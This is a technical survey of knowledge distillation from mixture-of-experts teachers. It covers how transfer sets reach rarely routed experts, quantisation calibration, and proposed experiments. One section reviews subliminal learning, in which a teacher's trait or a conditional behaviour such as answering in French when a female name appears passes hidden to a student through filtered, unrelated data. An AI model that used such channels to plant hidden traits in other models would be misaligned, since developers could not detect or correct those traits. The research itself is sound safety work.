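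*Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (2021) shows that a transfer set with d linearly independent inputs is enough to recover a dense linear teacher with d weights, and that adding more inputs never makes the student worse. If an MoE teacher had linear experts, each expert would need enough inputs of its own, so a million inputs routed to expert A could determine A completely and still leave every weight of expert B unknown.

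A dense teacher can pass on something that the transfer set leaves out. In the classic example, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from a transfer set of handwritten digits, then tested the student on all ten digits. The student made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test set, so it recognised about 87 per cent of the threes without having seen one before.

Most of the errors arose because the student had learned too low a bias for the digit 3. The bias is a constant that the network adds to a class's score for every image. Raising this bias by 3.5 cut the total to 109 errors. Only 14 of these were on threes, so the student recognised 98.6 per cent of threes, but errors on the other digits rose from 73 to 95. A more extreme transfer set, with only 7s and 8s, gave an error rate of 47.3 per cent, which fell to 13.2 per cent after a similar correction.

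The student could learn about 3s from the very small probabilities the teacher assigned to them, as in the earlier BMW example. The teacher might give one image of a 2 a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3 and another only one in a billion, and such differences indicate which features make an image look like a 3.

This eases the concern about gaps in a transfer set, but it doesn't carry over directly to MoE teachers. If a teacher stored some of its information about threes in an expert that the router used only for threes, its output probabilities for images of other digits would come from the rest of the network. From these, the student could still learn whatever the rest of the network encoded about threes, but not what that expert added.

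The correction also relied on information from outside the transfer set. *Revisiting Distillation and Incremental Classifier Learning* (2018) points out that Hinton and colleagues found the right adjustment by searching over the test set, which a developer can't do in practice. A language model also has no single constant to raise for a missing behaviour such as writing Icelandic verse, because the behaviour involves many different tokens in many contexts.

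In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) show that a dense teacher can even pass on facts that follow no pattern. They trained a small network to memorise points with random labels from three classes, then trained students on its output probabilities for 60 per cent of the points. These students labelled about 50 per cent of the remaining points correctly, compared with about 30 per cent for students trained on the plain labels, which is close to chance.

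In another of their tests, the teacher was a small transformer that had memorised a set of modular addition problems (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock). Given enough of the teacher's outputs, students recovered all the memorised answers that had been held back from them. Behrens and Zdeborová say such perfect recovery happens because the outputs are sufficient to determine the teacher's whole function. An MoE teacher's outputs cannot determine the function of an expert that took no part in producing them.

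### Traces outside the expert

A student can also get an unselected expert's abilities from another source, most simply its own pre-training. For example, a small model pre-trained on plenty of Icelandic verse doesn't need examples of it from the teacher.

The second way is through the teacher's other parameters. The text that trained the expert also changed the attention modules, the input token embeddings and the other experts that the router selected with it. Many of these contribute to the teacher's outputs on the transfer set. The derivation compares teachers that differ in only one expert, so it doesn't rule out traces of the same training elsewhere in the network.

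The best evidence that a student can sometimes learn from such faint traces is subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. A teacher instructed to love owls writes sequences of numbers. The developer discards anything that refers to owls and trains a student on the rest. Afterwards, the student is more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

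Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the teacher and student share their base parameters, one small enough gradient step on any output of the teacher moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, whatever the text is about. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) restate this theorem in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*. It appears to contradict the claim that an unselected expert leaves no trace.

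A simplified version of the theorem shows why the two are compatible. Let the student start at parameters θ₀ and let the teacher be at θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is a small change made by the teacher's extra training. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs on the transfer set with respect to the parameters, taken at θ₀. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. With a squared-error loss and a step size η, one gradient step moves the student by ηJᵀJΔ, and the inner product of this step with Δ is

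$$\Delta^{\top}\big(\eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta\big) = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

so the step can't lead away from the teacher. If both models are MoEs and neither selects expert e on the transfer set, every column of J that belongs to e is zero. Whatever the teacher's training changed inside e then drops out of JΔ, and the student's own copy of e receives no update. If the training changed nothing except e, then JΔ is zero and the student doesn't move at all. Anything that passes to the student has to come from changes in other parameters.

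In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) describe a small experiment on handwritten digits with a similar structure. Their networks had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. They trained the teacher on the digits, then trained a student with the same starting weights to match only the three spare outputs, on images of random noise. The student classified real digits with 55 per cent accuracy on average, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each update that pointed in the direction of better digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, although the student matched the spare outputs as well as before.

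The output weights for the digits did not affect what the student had to match, much as an unselected expert does not affect an MoE teacher's outputs. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives how learning one set of outputs changes the other, and shows that the effect comes entirely through the layers the two sets share, with exactly zero direct contribution from the separate output weights. This supports the idea that traces in shared parameters can carry a skill, at least in a small network.

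### Why subliminal learning needs a shared start

Subliminal learning works best when the teacher and student come from the same base model. Blank and colleagues explain both the effect and this condition with steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's internal activations to shift its behaviour. They found that the instruction to love an animal acts roughly like adding a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the teacher's numbers. Different models represent the same concept in different directions, so the signal doesn't affect a student with a different base model in the same way.

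*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) treats the teacher as essentially a random network when it generates the data. On this account, the link between the numbers and the trait arises by chance from the starting weights, so it holds only for a student with nearly the same weights.

Researchers also disagree about when subliminal learning occurs. Nief and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it results from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that restricts how the weights can change. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. In one of their tests, the student of a teacher that favoured cats named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time with the most restrictive form of LoRA and 3 per cent with full fine-tuning. But the effect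 also grew stronger with penalties that keep the weights small and with more data, which suggests that LoRA is only one of several ways to produce it.

The effect also varies widely in strength. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) obtained meaningful transfer from ordinary prompted teachers in only one of four models. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested five models and found that number sequences raised the probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal by 3 percentage points on average, with changes ranging from a slight fall in the smallest model to a rise of 9 points in Qwen2.5-7B.

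Some studies report transfer between different base models, and Feng and colleagues found a weak effect. They also discuss a related method, phantom transfer, in which the teacher writes ordinary answers and traits pass between models. However, follow-up work suggests that those answers contain subtle hints about the trait that a careful reader can often spot.

A small dense student normally starts from different weights than its MoE teacher, so it probably gains little from traces of this kind. The risk is greater when the two share a base model. This was probably the case when DeepSeek-AI merged specialist models into a single MoE, since all the specialists came from one base model.

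### Tests with a mixture-of-experts teacher

At least one study of subliminal learning has used an MoE teacher, though it didn't examine routing. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is, judging by its name, an MoE with about 3 billion active parameters. They trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions, and trained a copy of the original model on the answers. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3 to 44.1 per cent. A control student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6 per cent.

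With fine-tuning restricted to the attention modules in both teacher and student, the student reached 59.8 per cent. The teacher's experts stayed identical to the original model's, so all of its new skill came from changes to attention, which every token uses. This is direct evidence that a skill stored in an MoE teacher's shared parameters can reach a student through unrelated text.

Dubiński and colleagues saw a larger difference of the same kind in Qwen3.5-9B, whose name suggests a dense model, so the difference does not show that skills pass on more easily when they lie outside the experts. They taught the model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. With LoRA on the attention modules only, the students did so for 23.5 per cent of such prompts, compared with at most 1 per cent when the same form of LoRA was applied to all modules. Dubiński and colleagues suggest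 that transfer weakens as the number of trainable parameters grows, an explanation that does not involve routing and fits the findings of Feng and colleagues.

They also tried a student with a different base, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, which, judging by its name, is also an MoE. The student scored 9.5 per cent after training on the letter-counting teacher's answers, compared with 9.3 per cent for its control. When trained directly on letter counting, the student reached 80.9 per cent.

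No published experiment seems to have tested whether subliminal learning depends on which experts the router selects. A researcher could test this by fine-tuning only one rarely routed expert, then distilling the resulting model into a copy of the original on text for which the router never selects that expert. The student should not change, and any change would reveal a leak in the procedure. Repeating the test with the attention modules fine-tuned as well would show how much of the behaviour can reach the student through changes outside the expert.

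## How to measure whether a transfer set reaches every expert

A developer who has the teacher's weights can find out which experts a transfer set reaches by running the teacher over it and counting how often each expert is selected. Distillation from full output distributions already runs the teacher over every token, so counting adds almost no computation. If the teacher is only available as a service that returns text, its routing is hidden, and the developer can only look at what the transfer set contains. The developer can also use probability to estimate roughly how large the transfer set has to be before building it, although the simplest calculation greatly underestimates the size.

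### The chance of missing an expert

Suppose the router selects an expert with probability q on each token, and that the tokens are independent. Over n tokens the expected number of selections is nq, and the probability that the router never selects the expert is

$$(1-q)^n \approx e^{-nq}$$

The table applies this to a text of about a million tokens, which would be large for a calibration set, and to two larger texts whose size might suit distillation.

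| Text | Expected selections, q = 1 in 100,000 | Chance of a miss | Expected selections, q = 1 in a million | Chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 sequences of 2,048 tokens | 10.5 | 0.003% | 1.05 | 35% |
| 0.3 billion tokens | 3,000 | practically zero | 300 | practically zero |
| 4 billion tokens | 40,000 | practically zero | 4,000 | practically zero |

A model may have many rare experts, and the developer wants to reach all of them. If 100 experts each had a selection frequency of one in a million, a transfer set of about 9.2 million tokens, which is still small, would bring the chance of missing at least one of them below 1 per cent.

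By the same formula, if the router never selects an expert over n tokens, we can be about 95 per cent confident that the expert's selection frequency q is below 3/n, since e⁻³ is about 0.05. After a million tokens without a selection, for example, q is probably below three in a million on text of that kind.

These figures are calculated as if tokens were independent, which is far from true of real text. Under that assumption, a distillation run of a few hundred million tokens would reach practically every expert that matters.

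### Why the number of documents matters more

Suppose the router uses an expert only in one type of document, which makes up 1 in 100,000 sequences, and selects it for a tenth of the tokens in those documents. Its overall selection frequency is one in a million, as in the right-hand columns of the table. But a transfer set of 0.3 billion tokens, in sequences of 4,096, contains only about 73,000 sequences. The expected number of that type is 0.73, and the chance that there are none is e⁻⁰·⁷³, or 48 per cent.

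The expected number of selections is still 300, but about half of all such transfer sets would contain none, and most of the others would contain 400 or more. The developer can therefore infer very little about any particular transfer set from the average.

More generally, if a sequence that uses the expert at all contains about u selections of it, the chance of a miss is

$$e^{-nq/u}$$

In this example u is about 410, so 0.3 billion tokens protect against a miss only as well as about 730,000 independent tokens would. Four billion tokens would contain about ten sequences of the right type and miss the expert 0.006 per cent of the time. At the same rate per sequence, the 512 sequences in the table would miss it 99.5 per cent of the time.

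All of this assumes that the developer samples at random from text that includes the document type. A developer who distils only on mathematics may have excluded it, in which case adding more mathematics won't help. But a developer who knows which documents are missing can add a few hundred of them with little effort.

### How little rare tokens count in the loss

A transfer set can reach an expert without the student learning from it. In the example with 4 billion tokens, the router selects the expert for about 4,000 of them. Suppose the forward KL between teacher and student averages 0.1 over the whole transfer set but 5 on those tokens, so the student gets them badly wrong. They would add 0.000005 to the average, or 0.005 per cent of it. The training curve would look the same whether or not the student learned what the expert does.

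The student also gets few chances to learn. With 256 sequences in each batch, the run takes about 3,800 steps, and only about ten of them include a document of the right type. In each of those steps, the document is one of 256 sequences that determine the update to the student's parameters. Ten documents might be enough for the student to learn a simple formatting convention, but probably not a language.

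### Measures of expert coverage

*MODE* (2026), which concerns quantising models that process both images and text, gives the basic measure. For a text D, the count for expert e in layer ℓ is

$$c_e^{(\ell)} = \#\{x \in D : x \text{ selects expert } e \text{ at layer } \ell\}$$

It then compares texts by the cosine similarity of their counts. This is a reasonable check for broadly similar routing, but rare experts barely affect the result. Suppose two texts each select 127 of a layer's 128 experts 60,000 times per expert, and one text selects the last expert 600 times while the other never does. Their cosine similarity is still 0.9999996.

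For coverage, it is more useful to list the experts whose token counts fall below some minimum and record how many separate documents contributed to each count. *When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts* (2026) reports roughly this kind of data for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each expert contains three weight matrices, and 4,794 matrices received fewer than 1,024 tokens from the calibration set. That corresponds to 1,598 experts, or 26 per cent of the total. Of these, 133 received only one or two tokens and 67 received none.

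Counts for single experts can't show whether the transfer set covers the combinations of experts that the teacher uses. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) also counts how often the router selects each pair of experts in a layer for the same token. It records the experts' weights and outputs too, which help to distinguish selections that mattered from those that had little effect. The routing patterns changed when the study repeated its measurements on text generated from the same prompts with different random seeds. A developer whose transfer set consists of generated text should therefore count selections on the text used for distillation, because an earlier sample from the same prompts could have reached different experts.

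### Evidence from quantisation

The closest measured parallel to the coverage problem in distillation is quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, often four instead of sixteen. The usual methods need no retraining, only a small calibration set, and *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) describes this approach as the default route to efficient deployment. The calibration set provides sample inputs for each weight matrix, and the method rounds the weights so that the output error on those inputs stays small. In an MoE model, each expert is calibrated only on the tokens that the router sends to it.

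Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MoEQuant*, found that two common calibration texts gave the experts in the first MoE layer of Qwen1.5-MoE a long-tailed distribution of tokens. Gathering text from every domain seemed impractical to them, so they had the model write its own calibration set. Their method extends several candidate texts at once, one token at a time, and keeps those with the lowest value of

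$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(s_i \mid s_{1:i-1}) + \frac{\sigma}{\tau}$$

P is the probability the model assigns to each token of the text s, σ is the standard deviation of expert usage, and τ controls the weight given to balanced usage. The first term favours text to which the model assigns high probability, and the second favours text that uses the experts evenly.

*EAQuant* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) oversamples existing text. It starts with T tokens from Wikipedia articles (128 sequences of 4,096 tokens). If each token is routed to k of N experts, an equal share is kT/N tokens per expert. The method draws more text until every expert has received at least r times that share, and r = 2 worked best. For OLMoE with r = 2, each expert must receive at least 131,072 tokens.

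Both papers combine balancing with other improvements but also test it alone. The table shows average accuracy in per cent. The two papers use different tests, so their scores aren't comparable.

| Method and precision | Model | Without balancing | With balancing | Before quantisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoEQuant, 4-bit weights | Qwen1.5-MoE | 49.00 | 49.21 | 51.20 |
| MoEQuant, 4-bit weights | DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 39.01 | 39.87 | 40.86 |
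| MoEQuant, 4-bit weights | Mixtral-8x7B | 53.42 | 55.15 | 56.80 |
| EAQuant, 4-bit weights and activations | OLMoE | 66.69 | 67.78 | 70.28 |
| EAQuant, 3-bit weights, 4-bit activations | OLMoE | 63.30 | 63.65 | 70.28 |
| EAQuant, 3-bit weights, 4-bit activations | DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 62.75 | 62.86 | 69.44 |

Balancing helped every time, though by less than two points, and it's doubtful how much of the gain comes from the rare experts. Mixtral improved the most, but it has only eight experts per layer and so has the least room for very rare ones. When Hu and colleagues balanced the text, they also switched from Wikipedia to text the model had written. Afterwards all three models predicted Wikipedia text slightly worse and general web text better, which suggests that part of the gain came from calibrating on less specialised text. EAQuant avoids that problem but calibrates the experts on more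 tokens in total.

Accuracy on standard tests is a poor guide to what happens inside individual experts, and measuring inside the model gives a clearer result. In one layer of OLMoE, Fu and colleagues found that oversampling reduced the experts' average quantisation error by 19.4 per cent and lowered the error of 56 of the 64 experts, but the model's average accuracy changed only slightly.

*QuantaSpike* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which the method had to skip 7,854 of 18,432 expert entries for lack of calibration data. A more varied calibration set cut this to 4,944, but perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, stayed at 12.254. The additional experts may have done very little, or the test text may have hardly used them. An average over ordinary text can't show which.

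The Baichuan-M3 Team (2026) also generated its own calibration text for a medical model. *Baichuan-M3* reports that prompts from many domains activated nearly all the experts, and that the 4-bit version performed almost as well as the original on mainstream benchmarks. It gives no accuracy figures for the two versions and doesn't test an ordinary calibration set, so it does little to show that the extra coverage preserved performance.

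### Evidence that ordinary text may be enough

Lee, Chu and Song (2026), in *Q-Strata*, give a reason to worry less. Their method gives different weight matrices different numbers of bits, and tends to give fewer to experts that the calibration set seldom uses. That would be risky if the model's routing were very different in use. They therefore compared routing on the calibration and test texts by total variation distance, which is the fraction of a layer's selections that would have to move to make the two distributions equal:

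$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{e=1}^{N} \lvert s_e - s'_e \rvert$$

where s_e and s'_e are expert e's shares of the layer's selections on the two texts. Averaged over layers, the results were:

| Model | Calibration text to test text | Calibration text to equal use |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.009 | 0.042 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.026 | 0.074 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.032 | 0.120 |

The calibration routing was thus about three to five times closer to the test routing than to equal use. Forcing the experts into equal use may therefore prepare the model for text it will rarely process. When Lee and colleagues repeated the whole procedure on Qwen1.5-MoE with three different samples of calibration text, the perplexities differed by at most 0.08.

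But the calibration text, the test text and the three samples all came from the same collection of Wikipedia articles. The agreement shows that one sample of Wikipedia predicts routing on another, but it provides little evidence about routing on Icelandic verse or computer code. Total variation distance also has the same weakness as cosine similarity. An average routed expert in Qwen1.5-MoE receives a sixtieth of its layer's selections, or about 0.017, so the distance could be 0.026 even if the calibration text missed an average expert entirely, or a great many rarely routed ones.

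Results on MMLU, an exam that covers 57 subjects, support Lee and colleagues' approach more strongly. With an average of two bits per expert weight, each of the three models scored about 42 per cent under their uneven allocation and about 25 per cent, the level of guessing, under an equal one. Usage on Wikipedia therefore seems to be a fair guide to which experts need more precision for a broad exam, although the allocation also depends on how much rounding degrades each matrix. The models still scored well below the 58 to 70 per cent they reached at full precision, and the average doesn't show whether scores fell more in some subjects than in others.

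### Why calibration is only an analogue of distillation

When a model is quantised, an expert that receives no calibration tokens still has its weights. The method in *When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts*, for instance, rounds them to the nearest available values, so the router can still select a cruder version of the expert. A distilled student has no such fallback, because an expert that the teacher never selects on the transfer set has no effect on the student's training.

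The two procedures also use data differently. In distillation, the transfer set has to convey the teacher's knowledge, whereas a quantisation method mostly estimates summary statistics, such as the range of an expert's inputs and how those inputs vary together. *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), which corrects a model's internal activations with statistics from as few as 8,192 tokens, suggests that calibration data mainly provides stable estimates of this general kind and doesn't encode knowledge about particular tasks.

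Each expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B takes a 2,048-dimensional input, so at least 2,048 tokens are needed to estimate the full covariance of its inputs, and a few times that number might be plenty. No similar figure exists for teaching a student what the expert does. The number of tokens needed would depend on how complicated the behaviour is, how much of it the student already knows, and how well it fits with everything else the student is learning.

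A quantised model also keeps its experts separate, so calibrating one expert better needn't interfere with another. A dense student has to fit what it learns from all of them into the same parameters. For these reasons, the small gains from balanced calibration probably understate how much coverage matters in distillation, though we can't tell from them by how much.

The methods for finding neglected experts carry over more directly. A developer could count selections on a draft transfer set and add text until every expert passed a minimum, as Fu and colleagues do. Random sampling would be slow, since an expert with a frequency of one in 10,000 would need about 1.3 billion tokens to reach EAQuant's minimum for OLMoE. It would be quicker to work out what the few documents in which the router selected the expert have in common, and collect similar documents.

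### How on-policy distillation changes which experts are reached

In on-policy distillation the student writes the answers, so the developer can't count in advance how often the teacher will select each expert. If the prompt is an Icelandic request for a verse and the student replies in English, the teacher will use the experts it needs to read the request but may never use the ones it would need to write the verse in Icelandic.

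This can become self-perpetuating. A student that hasn't learned to write verse writes almost none, so it gets almost no feedback from which to learn. Suppose the teacher answers a certain kind of prompt in verse 30 per cent of the time, but the student does so only once in 10,000 answers. Over 40,000 answers, the teacher would produce about 12,000 answers in verse and the student about four.

The direction of the KL divergence affects how easily the student can escape. If the developer computes the divergence over the whole vocabulary, the student gets some feedback even about words that it didn't choose. Each token v has a raw score, or logit, which softmax turns into a probability. The derivatives of the two divergences with respect to the student's logit for v are

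$$\text{forward: } p_S(v) - p_T(v)$$

$$\text{reverse: } p_S(v)\left[\log\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_S \,\|\, p_T)\right]$$

A negative derivative means that training raises the token's score. Suppose again that only two tokens are possible and that the teacher gives token B a probability of 10 per cent. If the student gives it 0.1 per cent, the forward derivative is −0.099 and the reverse derivative is −0.0047, so forward KL pushes the student towards B about 21 times as hard as reverse KL does. If the student gives B a probability of one in a million, forward KL pushes about 8,600 times as hard. Reverse KL therefore does very little to raise the score of a token to which the student gives almost no probability, even when the teacher's experts strongly favour it.

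A sensible remedy is to train on the teacher's text first. The Baichuan-M3 Team had several specialist teachers write answers in their own domains and trained the student on them with a restricted form of forward KL. It then trained the student on its own text with reverse KL. The Qwen Team's strong-to-weak distillation also began with text from the teachers. The Baichuan-M3 Team justifies this order by training stability, but it should also help with coverage. The first stage activates experts that the teachers use for their own writing, and a student that has learned some of that behaviour is more likely to show it in the second stage.

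On-policy distillation could also reach experts that the teacher's own text does not. Students make mistakes that a strong teacher would never make, and the teacher's router might send garbled code or a contradictory proof to experts it seldom uses. The simplest check would be to log which experts the router selects throughout training, with separate counts for prompts, teacher-written answers and student-written answers. If an expert's count fell in the student's answers, that would be an early sign that the student was losing a type of behaviour.

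### Measuring divergence where an expert is active

A full set of counts still doesn't show what the student has learned. One way to get closer is to compare student and teacher only at the positions where the teacher's router selects a particular expert. If A_e is the set of those positions in a held-out text, the average divergence for expert e is

$$D_e = \frac{1}{\lvert A_e \rvert}\sum_{t \in A_e} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x_t) \,\|\, p_S(\cdot \mid x_t)\big)$$

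This gives a rare expert the same prominence as a busy one. In the earlier example, tokens with a divergence of 5 were not noticeable in an overall average of 0.1, but here they would give D_e = 5. The held-out text has to contain enough documents that activate the expert. If the router selects an expert for one token in a million, finding 1,000 selections takes about a billion tokens of random text, so a researcher would do better to search for suitable documents first.

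D_e can be high even if the student has learned what the expert does. The expert's tokens may be unusually hard to predict, and a small student may do badly on all hard tokens. The researcher should therefore compare them with other tokens on which the teacher is about equally uncertain. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, each token also passes through 383 other selected experts, any of which could cause the gap. Since an expert can affect later tokens through attention, D_e should ideally include the tokens that follow a selection too.

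### The masking test

To isolate the expert's contribution, a researcher could compare the student with the teacher, both with and without that expert switched on. The student should be closer to the full teacher if it has learned what the expert adds, and closer to the teacher without the expert otherwise.

For example, suppose the full teacher gives one word a probability of 80 per cent at some point in a text, and masking the expert lowers this to 5 per cent. The table shows two possible students and the forward KL from each version of the teacher to each student. For simplicity, it groups all other words into a single alternative.

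| Student's probability for the word | Divergence from full teacher | Divergence from masked teacher | Share of the expert's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.36 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| 60% | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

The last column shows how far the student has moved from the masked teacher towards the full one, on a scale where 0 is the masked teacher and 1 the full teacher. With ℓ = log(p/(1 − p)) for each model's probability p, it is

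$$\frac{\ell_{\text{student}} - \ell_{\text{masked}}}{\ell_{\text{full}} - \ell_{\text{masked}}}$$

The researcher should measure the same share in the student before distillation and subtract it, because the student may already predict the word as a result of its own pre-training. The researcher should also use only positions where masking substantially changes the teacher's output, because elsewhere the denominator is close to zero and the result is mostly noise.

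A researcher can mask an expert by setting its output to zero or by barring the router from selecting it, in which case the next-ranked expert takes its place. The two methods could give different results because the replacement may partly do the same job, particularly if it is a near-duplicate. Either method could also push the teacher into a state that didn't occur in training. Its output might then differ from what it would have produced if it had never acquired the expert's knowledge.

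The masking test also can't show whether a student resembles the masked teacher because of a coverage loss or a capacity loss. Telling the two apart requires several students that differ only in their transfer sets.

### A proposal for a decisive experiment

The design proposed below puts a known behaviour into a single expert and then varies how often that behaviour appears in the transfer set.

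The researcher first chooses a rarely routed expert and finds a type of document, such as knitting patterns, in which the router regularly selects it. The researcher then fine-tunes that expert, keeping the router and all other weights frozen, until the teacher ends every odd-numbered row of a pattern with the invented word "velt" and every even-numbered row with "sarn". No student could have learned this rule from pre-training. The original teacher is an exact version of the model without the behaviour, so comparing against it avoids the uncertainties of masking. If one expert is too small to learn the rule, the researcher could fine-tune several that the router tends to select together.

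Each transfer set would contain 100,000 sequences, of which 0, 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 would be knitting patterns. Each pattern would replace another sequence, so the amount of training would stay the same. Another set would contain knitting articles that have no numbered rows but for which the router still selects the expert. This set would have expert coverage without behaviour coverage, so it would show whether a high selection count is useful by itself.

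The students should be dense and come from a different base model than the teacher, to limit subliminal learning. The researcher would also train one student of each size directly on the rule. If that student learns the rule, a distilled student of the same size can't have failed for lack of capacity. The invented words make the results easy to classify. A student that uses both words correctly has inherited the behaviour, one that uses neither has dropped it, and one that adds the words to the wrong rows has distorted it.

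The experiment also needs a control teacher in which the same behaviour doesn't depend on routing. This could be a second copy of the MoE teacher with the rule trained into a shared expert. DeepSeek-MoE-16B would be convenient for this because it has both routed and shared experts. A dense teacher with the same rule and about the same accuracy could also serve as a control, but it would differ from the MoE teacher in many other ways.

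If the transfer set contains no knitting patterns or other text that activates the expert, the student of the MoE teacher can't learn the rule. The controls might still pass it on without any patterns, as Hinton and colleagues' dense teacher passed on much of what it had learned about the missing digit. If they do, routing prevents the student from learning something it would otherwise have picked up. If all the students need about the same number of patterns, including the behaviour in the transfer set matters much more than where the teacher stores it. Developers could then concentrate on the content of their transfer sets and worry less about expert counts.

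Knowing how many knitting patterns a student needs would also make it possible to estimate how large a random transfer set must be. If a student needed 100 patterns, and patterns made up 1 in 100,000 sequences of ordinary text, the set would need about 10 million sequences. At 4,096 tokens each, that is about 41 billion tokens, roughly ten times the largest text in the table of miss probabilities. A developer who knew to look for knitting patterns could get the same effect by adding 100 documents.

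A planted rule is likely to be more confined to one expert than most natural behaviours are, so the experiment would probably exaggerate the effect of routing. Repeating it with the rule spread over progressively more experts, including some frequently routed ones, would show how quickly the effect shrinks.

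## Activating more of the teacher's experts during distillation

A developer who finds that a transfer set misses some experts can add text that activates them, or change the teacher so that it runs more experts on each token than its router would normally select. Changing the teacher takes little work if the developer has the weights, and it lets experts that the router would not have selected influence the student. Three research groups have reported modest gains in average scores from such methods. None of them measured a rare behaviour, though, and running an expert on unfamiliar text may not teach the student what that expert does on the text it normally processes.

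### How much gate probability the selected experts hold

Kim, Chu and Yang first added up the gate probabilities of the selected experts in each layer while distilling three versions of Llama-MoE, a family of small models with 8 or 16 experts per layer. In most layers of all three models, the total was below 50 per cent, so the unselected experts held more than half of the gate probability. They take this as a sign that the student is missing a lot of useful knowledge.

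The figure is less striking when compared with an equal share. Two of the models select a quarter of their experts (4 of 16, or 2 of 8) and the third selects an eighth (2 of 16). If the router gave every expert the same probability, the selected ones would hold 25 or 12.5 per cent of the total. A share a little under 50 per cent could just mean that the router gives some experts somewhat higher probabilities than others, and Kim, Chu and Yang acknowledge that load balancing may have flattened the probabilities. Like average weight, gate probability is only a rough guide to an expert's importance.

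The measurement does show that switching on every expert is a drastic change. Llama-MoE rescales the selected experts' weights to sum to one. If four selected experts hold 40 per cent of the gate probability, they normally supply the layer's whole output. With all 16 experts switched on, their combined weight falls to 40 per cent, and the other twelve receive the remaining 60 per cent.

Kim, Chu and Yang increased the number of active experts in the 4-of-16 model step by step and distilled a student at each step. The students improved as the number rose, except when the teacher used all 16. Kim, Chu and Yang concluded that the students were gaining knowledge from the extra experts rather than learning from a better teacher, because the teacher's own scores did not consistently improve. They suggest that load balancing spreads knowledge of an input among experts by sending it to different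 ones over the course of training. If that is right, many of the extra experts hold knowledge similar to that of the selected ones, and using them would do little to transfer behaviour that only one expert supports.

### Knowledge Augmentation and the Student-Aware Router

Kim, Chu and Yang propose two methods. Knowledge Augmentation (KA) runs all but one of the N experts in each layer. A training step goes as follows:

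1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. In each MoE layer, the teacher usually keeps the N − 1 experts with the highest gate probabilities. With a small probability λ, it instead draws N − 1 experts at random according to their gate probabilities.
3. The teacher rescales the weights of those experts to sum to one and scores the student's answer.
4. The student takes a gradient step to reduce the reverse KL divergence.
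5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the teacher has scored the same answer M times.

In the main experiments, λ was 0.05 and M was 2. The random draw is meant to give the student slightly different versions of the teacher's knowledge, but it happens rarely and leaves out only one expert, so the two versions are probably very similar.

The Student-Aware Router (SAR) uses every expert but first retrains the teacher's router. After the student has written an answer, the developer adjusts the router's weights to reduce

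$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T \,\|\, p_S) + \beta L_b$$

where L_b is a load-balancing penalty and β is 0.01. The experts and the rest of the teacher stay fixed. The student then trains on the outputs of the adjusted teacher, again with reverse KL. The aim is to find a mixture of experts that this particular student can learn from easily.

SAR could be counterproductive for rare behaviours. The router's loss is high when the teacher gives a fair amount of probability to something the student almost never does. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 10 per cent and the student gives it 0.1 per cent, the router could reduce this loss by lowering the teacher's probability to 0.1 per cent, for instance by giving less weight to the expert that makes the token likely. The student would then have nothing to learn from the teacher about that token. Kim, Chu and Yang found that SAR shifted gate probabilities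 more in later layers, but they did not examine which behaviours became more or less likely.

### Results with Llama-MoE teachers

The student in these experiments was Sheared-Llama-1.3B, a dense model. The transfer set was 14,000 examples from Dolly, a public collection of instructions and answers, and all the models had trained on those examples before distillation. Kim, Chu and Yang tested the students on 500 other Dolly examples and four more instruction datasets. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer from 0 to 100.

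The table shows averages over the five datasets. KD is ordinary distillation with forward KL on the dataset's answers, and GKD is on-policy distillation with reverse KL. "All experts" is GKD with every teacher expert active.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | KD | GKD | All experts | KA | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-MoE-3.5B (4 of 16) | 24.75 | 20.92 | 25.07 | 25.32 | 25.71 | 25.91 |
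| Llama-MoE-3.5B (2 of 8) | 24.76 | 20.91 | 24.28 | 24.78 | 26.16 | 25.64 |
| Llama-MoE-3.0B (2 of 16) | 23.77 | 20.50 | 24.65 | 24.36 | 25.31 | 25.44 |
| Sheared-Llama-2.7B (dense) | 24.18 | 21.95 | 24.89 | – | – | – |

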